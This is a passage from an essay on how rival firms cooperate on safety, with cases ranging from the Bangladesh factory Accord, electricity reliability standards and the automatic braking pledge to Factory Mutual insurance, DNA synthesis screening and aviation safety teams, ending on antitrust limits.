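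Fear of lawsuits explains much of this split. Tesco and Carrefour, which had backed Walmart's plan in December, signed the Accord, while most big American retailers stayed out. But PVH, also an American company, had accepted binding arbitration before the collapse, so American law made signing less attractive but not impossible.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 brands at first and 220 by July 2015, with unions as equal partners | 17 brands at first, with no union as a party |
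| Who could enforce it | Unions as well as brands | Only the member companies |
| Inspections | An independent chief inspector, covering more than 1,600 factories | Outside firms that the Alliance approved, covering about 700 factories |
| Repairs completed, by its own count | About 85 percent by May 2018 | 93 percent by December 2018 |
| After 2018 | Successor agreements | Closed as planned at the end of the year |

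The repair figures do not show whether the weaker agreement, the Alliance, worked better or worse than the Accord. The Alliance's count was taken seven months later than the Accord's, and it leaves out factories that the Alliance had dropped for failing to make repairs. The two schemes also shared several hundred factories, so Alliance members benefited from repairs that the Accord's inspectors had demanded. If every brand had chosen the Alliance, its results might have been worse.

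The Accord's legal force mattered when brands failed to keep their promises. In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration for not making sure that their suppliers carried out repairs on time. Both settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. This puts the Accord on the fourth step of depth, penalties, which few agreements among competitors reach. However, it was the unions that enforced the agreement, not the competing brands, and the unions had no sales to lose by doing so.

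The Accord has also lasted longer than the Alliance, continuing through successive agreements for more than ten years. Some Alliance members set up a smaller successor called Nirapon. When the Accord's five years ended in 2018, many of its brands signed a follow-on agreement, which the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* describes as a transition. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government wanted the foreign inspectors to leave, and in 2020 the inspections passed to a national council that factory owners help run alongside brands and unions. The brands and unions signed an international version of the agreement in 2021 and renewed it in 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension of three more.

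### Electricity: four decades of voluntary rules

Electric utilities depend on one another physically. When a power line fails, its current shifts immediately to neighbouring lines. If those are already heavily loaded, they may overload and shut down too, and the failure can spread through several states within minutes. A utility that neglects its lines can therefore cause blackouts for other utilities' customers.

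On November 9, 1965, 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. In 1968 the utilities created what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) as a voluntary association. A bill in Congress had proposed federal action on reliability the year before, according to NERC's history of its standards. NERC's members agreed to follow common procedures to stop one failure from causing others.

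On August 14, 2003, heavily loaded power lines in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees. The operators' alarms did not work, and nobody saw how serious the problem was until it was too late. About 300 transmission lines failed and more than 50 million people lost power, at an estimated cost of $10 billion, according to Colorado Country Life's *Challenges Remain 50 Years After the Great Northeast Blackout*. The blackouts did mostly economic damage, but they were sudden, and the public blamed the industry.

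NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said soon afterwards that "either somebody broke the rules" or the rules were wrong. A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose lines had failed first, had broken several of NERC's standards, and that some of the standards were too vague to enforce. NERC could not have fined anyone even if its standards had been perfect. As in the five-firm example, even an enormous spillover did not deter a careless member without a sanction. FirstEnergy saved the whole cost of cutting back its trees, while people from Michigan to New York bore most of the damage.

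ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* says the voluntary system had worked reasonably well for 37 years. That is generous, since a large blackout hit the western states in 1996. Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11* records that utilities there responded the next year with their own compliance programme. The rest of the country kept the voluntary system.

The voluntary rules probably worked better while most utilities were monopolies. After many states opened their markets to competition, spending on protecting neighbouring utilities began to reduce a company's own profits. NERC saw the danger and asked Congress for legally binding standards several years before the 2003 blackout, but Congress considered the idea without passing it.

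After the blackout, the task force recommended compulsory standards, and in the summer of 2005 Congress passed a law that allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Under the law, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*, NERC develops the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has authority over them. The first 83 standards became binding in June 2007, more than forty years after the first blackout.

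Compulsory standards have not ended large blackouts. In September 2011 a failure that began in Arizona cut power to about 2.7 million customers there and in southern California and Mexico. But regulators could penalise the companies responsible, which nobody could do in 2003. Ten years after the standards became binding, Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* asked whether their benefits justified the cost, and argued that standards alone could not keep up with new threats to the grid.

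### What the disasters supplied

Each disaster led companies to take safety measures they had previously refused or neglected. The oil companies bought emergency equipment, the clothing brands paid for inspections, and the utilities wrote common rules after 1965. But the firms in these industries did not then agree to punish one another for falling short. Unions and arbitrators provided the penalties in Bangladesh, and Congress provided them for electricity. The oil industry left penalties to a regulator that seldom imposed them for anything beyond missing documents.

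People also responded to these disasters with plans that already existed. The unions could give the brands ten days to decide because the unions had already spent three years on the text. Congress adopted an idea that NERC had been promoting since the 1990s. When the government needed an offshore safety rule quickly, it based one on API's 1993 voluntary standard, which left out some good practices. BSEE's *Latest SEMs News* lists six requirements that the government later added, including workers' authority to stop dangerous work. An agreement drafted before a disaster can therefore determine what rivals sign, even where they will not sign anything until people have died.

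Disasters do not always lead rivals to cooperate. Tazreen and Garib & Garib are both counterexamples. We cannot use these industries to estimate how often a disaster is enough to produce cooperation, because they are well known partly for their disappointing results. They do suggest that the size of a disaster is a poor guide to how closely rivals cooperate afterwards. Three Mile Island killed nobody and led to mutual inspection, while Deepwater Horizon killed eleven people, cost tens of billions of dollars and led to a safety centre that most operators did not join.

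## Cooperation under the threat of law

A law put penalties behind the electrical industry's safety rules, and the prospect of a law might also persuade firms to agree on rules before anybody gets hurt. A technical director of the American appliance makers' association once said that the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government".

### Buying off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models cooperation under the threat of law as a game with three moves. First, an industry decides how far to cut its pollution voluntarily. The public then sees the cut and decides whether to organise and lobby for a law, which the industry would lobby against. Finally, the firms produce and sell under whatever rules result.

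Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public, but organising and lobbying for it would cost 4. The public would gain 6 overall, so the industry can prevent the law by volunteering measures worth slightly more than 6 to the public. If the campaign cost only 1, the industry would have to offer more than 9. If it cost more than 10, nobody would campaign and the industry would not need to offer anything. When political organising costs less, the threat of a law is more credible and firms do more to avoid it.

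Voluntary measures can forestall a law only up to a point, because the public can accept them and still lobby for more. If lobbying is very cheap, no offer the firms can afford will stop it, so they may do nothing until the law passes. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that firms may regulate themselves less if governments pay for consumer groups to take part in politics.

In the full model, forestalling a law leaves both the firms and the public better off than if the firms had done nothing and the public had fought for a law, provided that neither side's lobbying much affects how well the other's works. But it may leave pollution further from the ideal level than a law would have. In 1995, six big Wall Street firms tightened their controls on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset, to head off legal restrictions. Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives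 from regulation in 2000 and imposed rules only in 2010, after a financial crisis. Nobody can say how much the voluntary controls contributed to the delay.

The model also assumes that firms cannot reverse their voluntary measures, which is true when they install new equipment but not when they only make a promise. Firms can forestall a law more easily together than separately, because when they act separately, each would like its rivals to pay for preventing the law. Maxwell and colleagues want competition law to allow such coordination, but carmakers have also colluded to hold back cleaner technology.

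To test the model, they looked at releases of 17 toxic chemicals in each American state from 1987 to 1992, which fell by 40 percent overall. They measured the threat of regulation by the share of residents who belonged to either of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Because pollution may itself affect who joins, they used membership predicted from education, voting and other characteristics instead of actual membership. States with higher predicted membership released less per dollar of goods shipped, and their release rates fell more over the period after accounting for starting levels.

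The result depends on how good the prediction is. States with many graduates may also attract newer and cleaner factories, in which case pollution would be lower there even without any threat. A second comparison has a similar weakness. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut the 17 chemicals voluntarily, and over the next three years releases fell by 42 percent, against 22 percent for other reported chemicals. But a 1990 law had already ordered an end to the production of two of the 17, which damage the ozone layer, so ordinary regulation may explain part of the gap. The data also cover only emissions, so they cannot show whether rivals cooperated or each company responded to the threat alone.

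### Signing under pressure and keeping the promise

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when firms keep their promises. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a federal policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

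Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

A government that threatens an industry may therefore collect more signatures, but some will come from firms that want protection and plan to change little. However, the plants that promised without being threatened may have been more conscientious to begin with, so the study does not prove that threats make firms less sincere. Its finding about surveillance is more useful in practice, because a regulator can keep inspecting firms regardless of why they signed.

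### Twenty carmakers and automatic brakes

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In September 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, challenged carmakers to make it standard. Ten agreed that month. By March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market had agreed, and IIHS (2016) announced that virtually all their new cars would have the system by September 2022.

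No single crash prompted the pledge. Rear-end crashes killed 1,705 people in the United States in 2012, according to Fortune (2016), but in many separate accidents. MyCarDoesWhat (2016), a safety campaign, reported that road deaths rose by 8 percent in 2015, the largest yearly percentage rise in 50 years. IIHS attributed the challenge to growing evidence that the brakes worked.

Safety advocates saw the pledge as a way to avoid a law. In January 2016 three of them had petitioned NHTSA for a binding rule, and a letter published by the Center for Auto Safety (2016) accuses the agency of negotiating with the industry "behind closed doors" to prevent one. The petition cannot have started the talks, because the first ten companies had joined four months earlier. But NHTSA was already working on a rule for heavy trucks, and carmakers could reasonably expect one for cars to follow.

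The pledge was modest. A car qualified if its brakes cut its speed by at least 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by at least 5 in both. A qualifying car that approached an obstacle at 12 miles an hour could still hit it at 2. Companies reported their own figures, and nobody could penalise a company that fell short. On the scale of depth, the pledge ranks as a common standard with some public monitoring.

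All 20 companies kept it. The deadline applied to vehicles built between September 2022 and August 2023, and IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that every company had fitted the brakes to at least 95 percent of the lighter vehicles it made that year. Cars with manual gearboxes and heavier pickups had later deadlines. The slower companies left much of the work until the end, as figures from IIHS and NHTSA show:

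| Share of lighter vehicles with the brakes | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis | 6% | 96% | 96% |
| General Motors | 20% | 73% | 98% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 75% | 99% |
| Porsche | 0% | 70% | 96% |

IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) adds that Stellantis had reached only 43 percent in 2021. Such late jumps suggest that the deadline mattered to these companies. It probably mattered less to Toyota and Volvo, which already planned to fit the brakes to most or all of their models by 2018. NHTSA gave carmakers another reason to act by saying it would start rating the brakes on 2018 models.

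MITRE (2025), a research organisation that analyses data for carmakers and NHTSA, found that vehicles with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often than those without it. The study covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to CollisionWeek's *Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports that the reduction grew from 46 percent for models from 2015 to 2017 to 52 percent for those from 2021 to 2023, but that systems designed to detect pedestrians and cyclists cut crashes with them by only 9 percent.

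These figures measure the technology's effect on crashes, but the pledge deserves credit only for cars that would otherwise have lacked it. If 70 percent of new cars would have had the brakes anyway, fitting them to the rest would cut these crashes among new cars by about 22 percent rather than 49 percent. IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, but any such estimate depends on a guess about what carmakers would have done without the pledge.

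### The law arrives anyway

A binding rule eventually followed the pledge. Congress ordered NHTSA to write it in 2021, and the agency issued it in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and must detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The deadline for most carmakers was September 2029.

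The carmakers' trade association called the rule "disastrous" and challenged it in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving most companies until September 2031. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that the brakes on 2025 models still struggled in tests at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because 90 percent of new cars already have some form of the system. That figure covers brakes that meet only the 2016 standard, so it does not show that carmakers could easily meet the new one.

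In 2016 NHTSA said the pledge would bring the brakes to all new cars three years sooner than a rule could. The advocates replied that a rule would take three or four years to write, while the pledge gave companies more than six. The agency's record supports its own estimate. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that by 2022 the agency had finished six of the 22 rules Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, all six of them late. The pledge probably put basic versions of the brakes in cars sooner, but it may also have delayed better ones if it made a rule seem less urgent between 2016 and 2021.

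### Securities dealers and the shotgun behind the door

Securities dealers in the United States accept far deeper obligations. After share prices collapsed in October 1929, Congress passed new securities laws and in 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Stock exchanges already disciplined their own members, but many dealers traded outside the exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 let those dealers form associations to write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. William Douglas, who then chaired the SEC, described the government's role in self-regulation as keeping a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use".

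The dealers' association, founded in 1939, discouraged free riding by letting members give one another discounts that they refused to outsiders. A dealer who stayed out therefore had little chance of profiting from new share issues. In 1983 Congress required nearly every firm that traded securities with the public to join. The association merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which AI developers later took as a model for a body of their own.

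FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 brokers, and the firms' fees pay for much of its work. Its staff examine each firm at least every four years, and riskier firms more often. It can fine, suspend or expel members, and expulsion generally ends a firm's business with the public. In 2021 it ordered the trading company Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including compensation to customers. Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects it and can remove its directors. FINRA now resembles a private regulator more than an agreement among rivals, because it has professional examiners and a board on which outsiders outnumber industry members.

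Critics have long argued that an industry body will go easy on the industry. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on Nasdaq, a market owned by the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), were avoiding certain prices, which kept trading costs high. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to police the dealers, and NASD agreed to spend $100 million more on oversight. NASD and its successor, FINRA, also missed the fraud of Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq whose firm was a member. The SEC missed it too, despite repeated tips, so direct government supervision was not obviously better.

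Others object that FINRA has too much power for a private body. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA's most severe sanction would then depend on the government, as INPO's influence over Peach Bottom did.

### Would anyone believe the threat without a disaster?

Governments threaten far more laws than they pass, so executives may ignore a threat until a catastrophe makes legislators serious about acting on it. If executives do wait, the threat of regulation is only one way that disasters lead rival firms to cooperate, and it would not produce cooperation without a disaster.

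The braking pledge is weak evidence against this objection. Twenty rivals agreed on a standard without a visible disaster, while their regulator was openly saying that a rule would take years. The threat of a rule may have been enough because the companies gave up so little by making the promise, or ratings and customers may have mattered more. Recent scandals over General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags had also put pressure on NHTSA to be tougher, which a defender of the objection could cite. But they concerned hidden defects that came to light over years, and neither involved a lack of automatic brakes.

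The securities case gives the objection more support. The dealers' association depended on the SEC, which Congress had created after the 1929 crash. Yet the Maloney Act came nine years after the crash, and compulsory membership came 45 years after that. By then the threat came from the SEC's legal powers, which did not weaken as people forgot the crash. A disaster can therefore make threats credible for decades if it leads lawmakers to create a strong regulator.

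Not every regulator was created in response to a disaster. Congress began regulating car safety in 1966, after long hearings on deaths that had accumulated one crash at a time. The committee report on the bill said that voluntary standards had "largely failed". Fifty years later, the agency that grew out of that law got carmakers to sign a modest pledge, but it still needed a binding rule to penalize them for inadequate brakes.

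## Cooperation without a disaster behind it

The carmakers that promised automatic brakes were not responding to a disaster, but they gave up little and could expect regulation. A stronger counterexample would involve firms that gave up more or faced no government pressure. The best candidates are textile mills, gene synthesis and aviation, though each may have an earlier catastrophe or a threatened law in its history.

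### Mill owners who insured one another

In 1835, during an economic slump, fire insurance premiums were rising for all mill owners, regardless of their fire records. *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*, from the business history library Hagley, describes how Zachariah Allen responded. Allen had fitted his woollen mill in Providence, Rhode Island, with fire doors and other protection that few American mills yet had, but his insurer refused to charge him less for it. So he and other careful owners founded a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders. It covered only well-protected factories and returned any premiums left over at the end of the term.

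Ordinary insurance had removed a reason to prevent fires. Suppose pumps and sprinklers cut the expected fire losses of a $100,000 mill from $1,500 a year to $500. Atkinson (1900), in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, put the cost of the equipment at up to about 2.5 percent of the value it protected, or $2,500 for this mill. An uninsured owner would recover that cost within two and a half years. But if an insurer charged every mill $1,500, the owner would pay for the equipment and the insurer would keep the savings. Allen's company returned the savings to the owner.

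Most insurers were slow to copy this. The Richmond Fed cites the sociologist Marc Schneiberg's view that even in 1904, insurance rates typically did not reward fire-resistant building. In 1916 the zoologist Maynard Metcalf complained that fire insurance "has removed the individual motive for fire prevention".

The mutual also gave competitors a reason to care about one another's fires. When a cotton mill burned down, its rivals would normally gain because there was less cloth on the market, a negative spillover in the terms of the five-firm example. But members of the mutual had to help pay for the fire. They signed notes promising up to five times their cash premium if losses ran high, much as reactor owners now owe a levy after another owner's accident. By 1900, none of the associated companies had asked members for extra money in fifty years.

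Edward Atkinson, who wrote the 1900 account, had run the group's Boston company since 1878. Before then, the companies' presidents or secretaries had visited each mill about once a year. Atkinson cancelled the insurance of mills that would not meet the standard, and the companies began joint inspections every three months. Atkinson and the chief inspector once separately graded every mill from one to five. They disagreed by two points on one mill and by one point on fewer than ten.

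Around 1880 Atkinson decided to make automatic sprinklers a condition of insurance, although two of the other insurance officers firmly opposed them. More than half of the installation work was done within ten years and the rest within twenty.

Members even shared figures about their costs. Atkinson suspected that bad lubricating oil was causing fires and collected data from nearly 100 cotton mills. Fifty-five mills making similar cloth paid from 29 cents to $1.05 a gallon for oil. He printed the figures in a table without names and told each owner only which line was theirs. Several members later reported that they had saved more on oil in two years than their insurance had cost.

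No disaster clearly prompted any of this. The fire that destroyed much of lower Manhattan began in mid-December 1835, too late to explain the premiums Allen had already complained about. The stricter inspections came a few years after huge fires in Chicago (1871) and Boston (1872) ruined many ordinary insurers, but Atkinson's reasons for the inspections were larger mills, faster machinery, new dyes and the arrival of mineral oil and electricity. In 1860 the Pemberton Mill in Lawrence, Massachusetts, which the mutual insured, collapsed and burned, killing about a hundred workers. Atkinson mentions it only because of a dispute over the claim.

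There was also little threat of regulation. Atkinson once wrote to the mayor of Boston about a dangerous building going up in the city. The building inspector agreed that it was dangerous but could do nothing because it was legal. The building burned seven years later, and people died.

Factory Mutual, as the group became known, is therefore the clearest counterexample to the claim that rivals cooperate on safety only after a disaster. Its success is harder to measure, because a company that insures only careful owners will have few fires even if it prevents none. The paper mills are better evidence, because their losses had been far above average and the mutuals kept insuring them, but raised their rates and got owners to rebuild the roofs. In the ten years to 1900, Atkinson's company had no loss above $5,000 at any paper mill.

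The arrangement has also lasted. According to FM's *Our history*, the group's 42 companies had merged into three by 1987 and into one, FM, in 1999. FM now insures about a third of the thousand largest American companies. Its own engineers do the inspecting, so rivals no longer check on one another.

But mill owners were mostly protecting their own property. Atkinson also spent years asking Boston's mayors and school committees to replace useless fire escapes on the city's schools. Safer schools did not lower anyone's premium, and each body said another was responsible. By 1900, when Atkinson gave up, he had come to believe the popular claim in the case of schools, writing that the remedy "waits for the slaughter of a number of children".

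Ordinary insurers are a much weaker counterexample. Seventy-five of them formed a national board on July 18, 1866, to set guidelines for coverage and reduce fires, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A fire had destroyed much of Portland, Maine, two weeks earlier.

### DNA makers and a newspaper's order

Some companies make DNA from genetic sequences that laboratories send them, then deliver it by post. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA to a flat in London. The delivery drew considerable attention to screening orders, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) from EBRC, a consortium of researchers and companies in engineering biology. Such a short segment is generally harmless and nobody was hurt, so the episode doesn't count even as a warning shot, but it had a similar effect.

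In November 2009 five competitors, Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to screen their orders and customers. They called their group the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. According to ATUM (formerly DNA2.0), the first of the agreement's five parts has members compare the full sequence of every gene order with a shared database of regulated pathogens. The other four cover checking customers, keeping records, refusing and reporting suspicious orders, and obeying the law.

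Government pressure explains the companies' cooperation better than the 2001 anthrax letters, which a defender of the popular claim could cite. The letters killed five Americans and made biological attacks a priority for the government, but they were sent eight years before the companies cooperated, and the anthrax did not come from a DNA company. American officials were working on screening guidance, which they issued in 2010, and the companies said they wanted to support such efforts. The guidance was voluntary, so the threat was mild, but companies that had already agreed on a method were in a good position to influence the guidance.

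A company that skips screening can charge less and deliver faster. If screening costs $5 an order, it adds 1 percent to the price of a $500 order but 10 percent to a $50 order. As DNA gets cheaper, companies will be more tempted to undercut their rivals by skipping screening, unless screening gets cheaper too.

The consortium's founders said they had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009). A later statement carried by SynBioBeta says the consortium "has grown to represent" about 80 percent. Both figures come from the companies, and either the rest of the market grew just as fast or the figures are rough. The value of screening depends heavily on the sellers that do not take part, whereas a sprinkler protects a mill whatever other mills do.

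Members have kept improving the system, and updated their protocol in 2017. The companies had no agreed way to measure their software's accuracy, so a working group later had four developers of screening tools check the same sequences and compare results, as *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* reports. One difficulty was the lack of a clear common definition of a dangerous sequence.

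The most impressive joint work was prompted by a study rather than by harm to anyone. A team led by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft tested whether screening software would recognise harmful proteins redesigned with AI, and the software missed thousands of them. The team included people from Battelle and RTX BBN, which both develop screening software, according to Microsoft. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) describes how the team developed and deployed better detection methods, treating the gap as security researchers treat a software flaw.

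Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House required laboratories with federal research money to buy only from companies that screened. In May 2025 a new president ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening a legal duty. At the start of 2026, neither American nor EU law required every seller to screen.

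The consortium has passed the ten-year test of durability, but its agreement is still mainly a common standard. No attack using DNA from a commercial supplier is publicly known, but none was known before 2009 either, so the absence of attacks is weak evidence of whether the screening works.

### Airlines after the crashes

People often treat aviation as a model for AI. Simpson and colleagues draw four of their eight lessons from it, and OpenAI later cited the airlines as a precedent. But two aviation arrangements are easily confused. The first, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), clearly followed disasters.

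Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people, according to AeroSafety World (2007). Two crashes in 1996, a ValuJet flight in Florida and a TWA flight off Long Island, accounted for 340 of the deaths. Bozin recalls in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* that the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the main pilots' union formed a joint safety team in January 1997. The next month, a White House commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. The industry's team then joined with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and other unions to form the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

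To decide which dangers to tackle first, CAST took a list of serious accidents between 1987 and 1996 and sorted them by type. For each major type, one group of experts reconstructed what had gone wrong, step by step, and proposed remedies. The first group studied ten crashes in which pilots had flown a working plane into the ground, and proposed 106 possible remedies. A second group assessed whether each remedy was practical, affordable and quick enough, and whether it would need a long regulatory process.

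A permanent team of analysts then ranked the projects. It gave each past accident a score for severity and estimated how likely each project would have been to prevent it. In simplified form, the value of a project is

sum over all accidents of (severity × chance that the project would have prevented the accident).

Suppose one crash killed everyone on board and another killed a tenth of those on board. Their severities are then 1 and 0.1. A project with a 50 percent chance of preventing the first crash is worth 0.5, while one certain to prevent the second is worth 0.1. The first project therefore has priority unless it costs far more. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) still reports risk this way. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents in those years as equivalent to the loss of 13.9 full planes.

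CAST expected the chosen projects to cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and to lower the average cost of accidents from $90 a flight to $32, which would save more than $670 million every year. With returns like these, many of the projects may have been worth an airline's money even if its rivals did nothing, but a single airline lacked detailed knowledge of everyone else's accidents.

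By 2007, CAST estimated that its projects had removed 73 percent of the risk of dying in an accident. The actual fatality rate had fallen by 83 percent, according to *CAST Safety Enhancements*. CAST cannot claim credit for the whole fall, because Werfelman (2024) reports research showing that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has halved in each of the past five decades. If American risk would have halved anyway, it fell to about a third of the level that the trend alone would have produced. Part of the remaining difference was probably luck, because the starting period included the unusually bad years before CAST.

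People involved also disagree about who deserves the credit. *How the U.S. airline industry drastically improved air travel safety*, published by the pilots' union ALPA, gives most of it to pilots and airlines. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* emphasises how the agency changed its oversight.

### Pooling near misses

The second arrangement began in 2007, when crashes had become rare. The FAA and the airlines started pooling data from flight recorders and safety reports in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, which later studied carmakers' automatic brakes, runs the database and removes details that identify the airline. Analysts can then see, for example, that planes from many airlines are getting ground-proximity warnings on the same approach, a pattern that each airline might miss if it looked only at its own flights.

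The programme also depends on people reporting their own mistakes. The FAA (2016) says it does not want operators to hide a mistake "because they are afraid they will be punished". In the oldest American scheme, which dates from 1976, pilots send their reports to NASA instead of the FAA, and NASA removes the names. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

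A disaster did lead to protected reporting. In December 1974 a TWA plane approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. As with the eleven valve failures before Three Mile Island, useful information had stayed inside one company.

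The 2007 pooling is a stronger counterexample, though an imperfect one, because a Comair jet had crashed in Kentucky in August 2006, killing 49 people. But CAST had long intended to study incidents as well as accidents, and had begun studying near collisions on runways several years before that crash. It had also set up a turbulence team in 1999 because turbulence caused more serious injuries than anything else, although it had killed only four people in 50 years.

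The airlines did not need a new disaster for each new step, but they relied on habits of cooperation that earlier disasters had helped to create. Under a rule that counts only disasters from the previous few years, their data pooling would qualify as cooperation without a disaster. But the pooling might never have begun if the crashes of the 1990s had not brought the same companies together.

Pooling reports of near misses also fails if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there since October 2021, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

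CAST and the data programme mainly share information and agree on common measures. CAST cannot punish a member, though the FAA can turn some of CAST's recommendations into rules. According to *CAST Safety Enhancements*, CAST and similar teams have moved into a broader body, the US Aviation Safety Team.

### Scientists who stopped

Scientists once went further than any of these companies. In July 1974 eleven researchers led by Paul Berg asked biologists everywhere to pause certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. No accident had happened, but the researchers thought the results might be dangerous. Biologists appear to have kept to the pause until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and replaced most of it with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The pause was a limit on pace, the fifth step on the scale of depth.

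The scientists were competing to publish first, but they were not rival firms. They had no investors who would lose money from a delay, and most depended on the same few public funders. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the conference's approach into conditions for its grants, so a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. Private companies were free to ignore these conditions, though many followed them. Asilomar is evidence that competitors can stop before anyone is hurt, but it tells us little about whether companies would do so with a valuable product at stake.

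### What took the place of a disaster

| Arrangement | Disaster or threat behind it | What else moved the members | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory Mutual, 1835 | None found | Lower premiums | Inspection and penalties |
| DNA screening, 2009 | Government guidance in preparation | A reporter's order and low cost | Common standards |
| CAST, 1997 | Crashes and a government target | Savings from fewer accidents | Common standards |
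| Pooled flight data, 2007 | None recent enough to explain it | Near misses, and trust built up in CAST | Shared information |

The mill owners cooperated most deeply, with the least outside pressure, because they could deny cheap insurance to an owner who neglected the sprinklers while careful owners kept theirs. The DNA makers have no similar penalty, since a company that leaves their consortium can go on selling DNA. Its customers could punish it by buying elsewhere, and the 2024 American plan would have required laboratories with federal money to do so.

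Insurance works best when the damage falls on the buyer. Atkinson would not offer mutual insurance in crowded city districts, because a careful owner there might have "a very dangerous neighbor" whom nobody could inspect or expel.

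## When cooperation on safety turns into collusion

The New England mill owners cooperated to prevent fires, but competitors can use the same kind of meeting to agree to do less for safety. In the five-firm example with a spillover of 10, a precaution costs each firm 2 and brings it 1.4 if all five take it. Suppose that customers now want the precaution, so that a firm gains 3 in sales if it alone has it and loses 3 if it alone lacks it. Each firm will take the precaution, the gains in sales will cancel out, and each will end up 0.6 worse off than if none had taken it. The five would therefore profit from agreeing to omit the precaution, which would leave everyone it would have protected worse off.

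### What the law allows

American antitrust law restricts agreements among rivals because companies can use them to raise prices, hold back supply or stop improving their products. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts apply the ban in two main ways. They condemn *per se*, without hearing the companies' reasons, agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The federal government, the states and private parties can all sue, and private parties can win three times their losses.

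Legal risk tends to rise with the depth of cooperation:

| Form of cooperation | Usual position in American law | What makes it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data on hazards | Usually lawful | Revealing prices or release dates |
| Open technical standards | Rule of reason | Shutting out a rival's product |
| Testing one another's products | Usually lawful | Revealing unreleased plans |
| Penalties for members | Depends on the penalty | Refusing to deal with a competitor |
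| Agreed limits on output or timing | Often illegal *per se* | Any binding promise to hold back |

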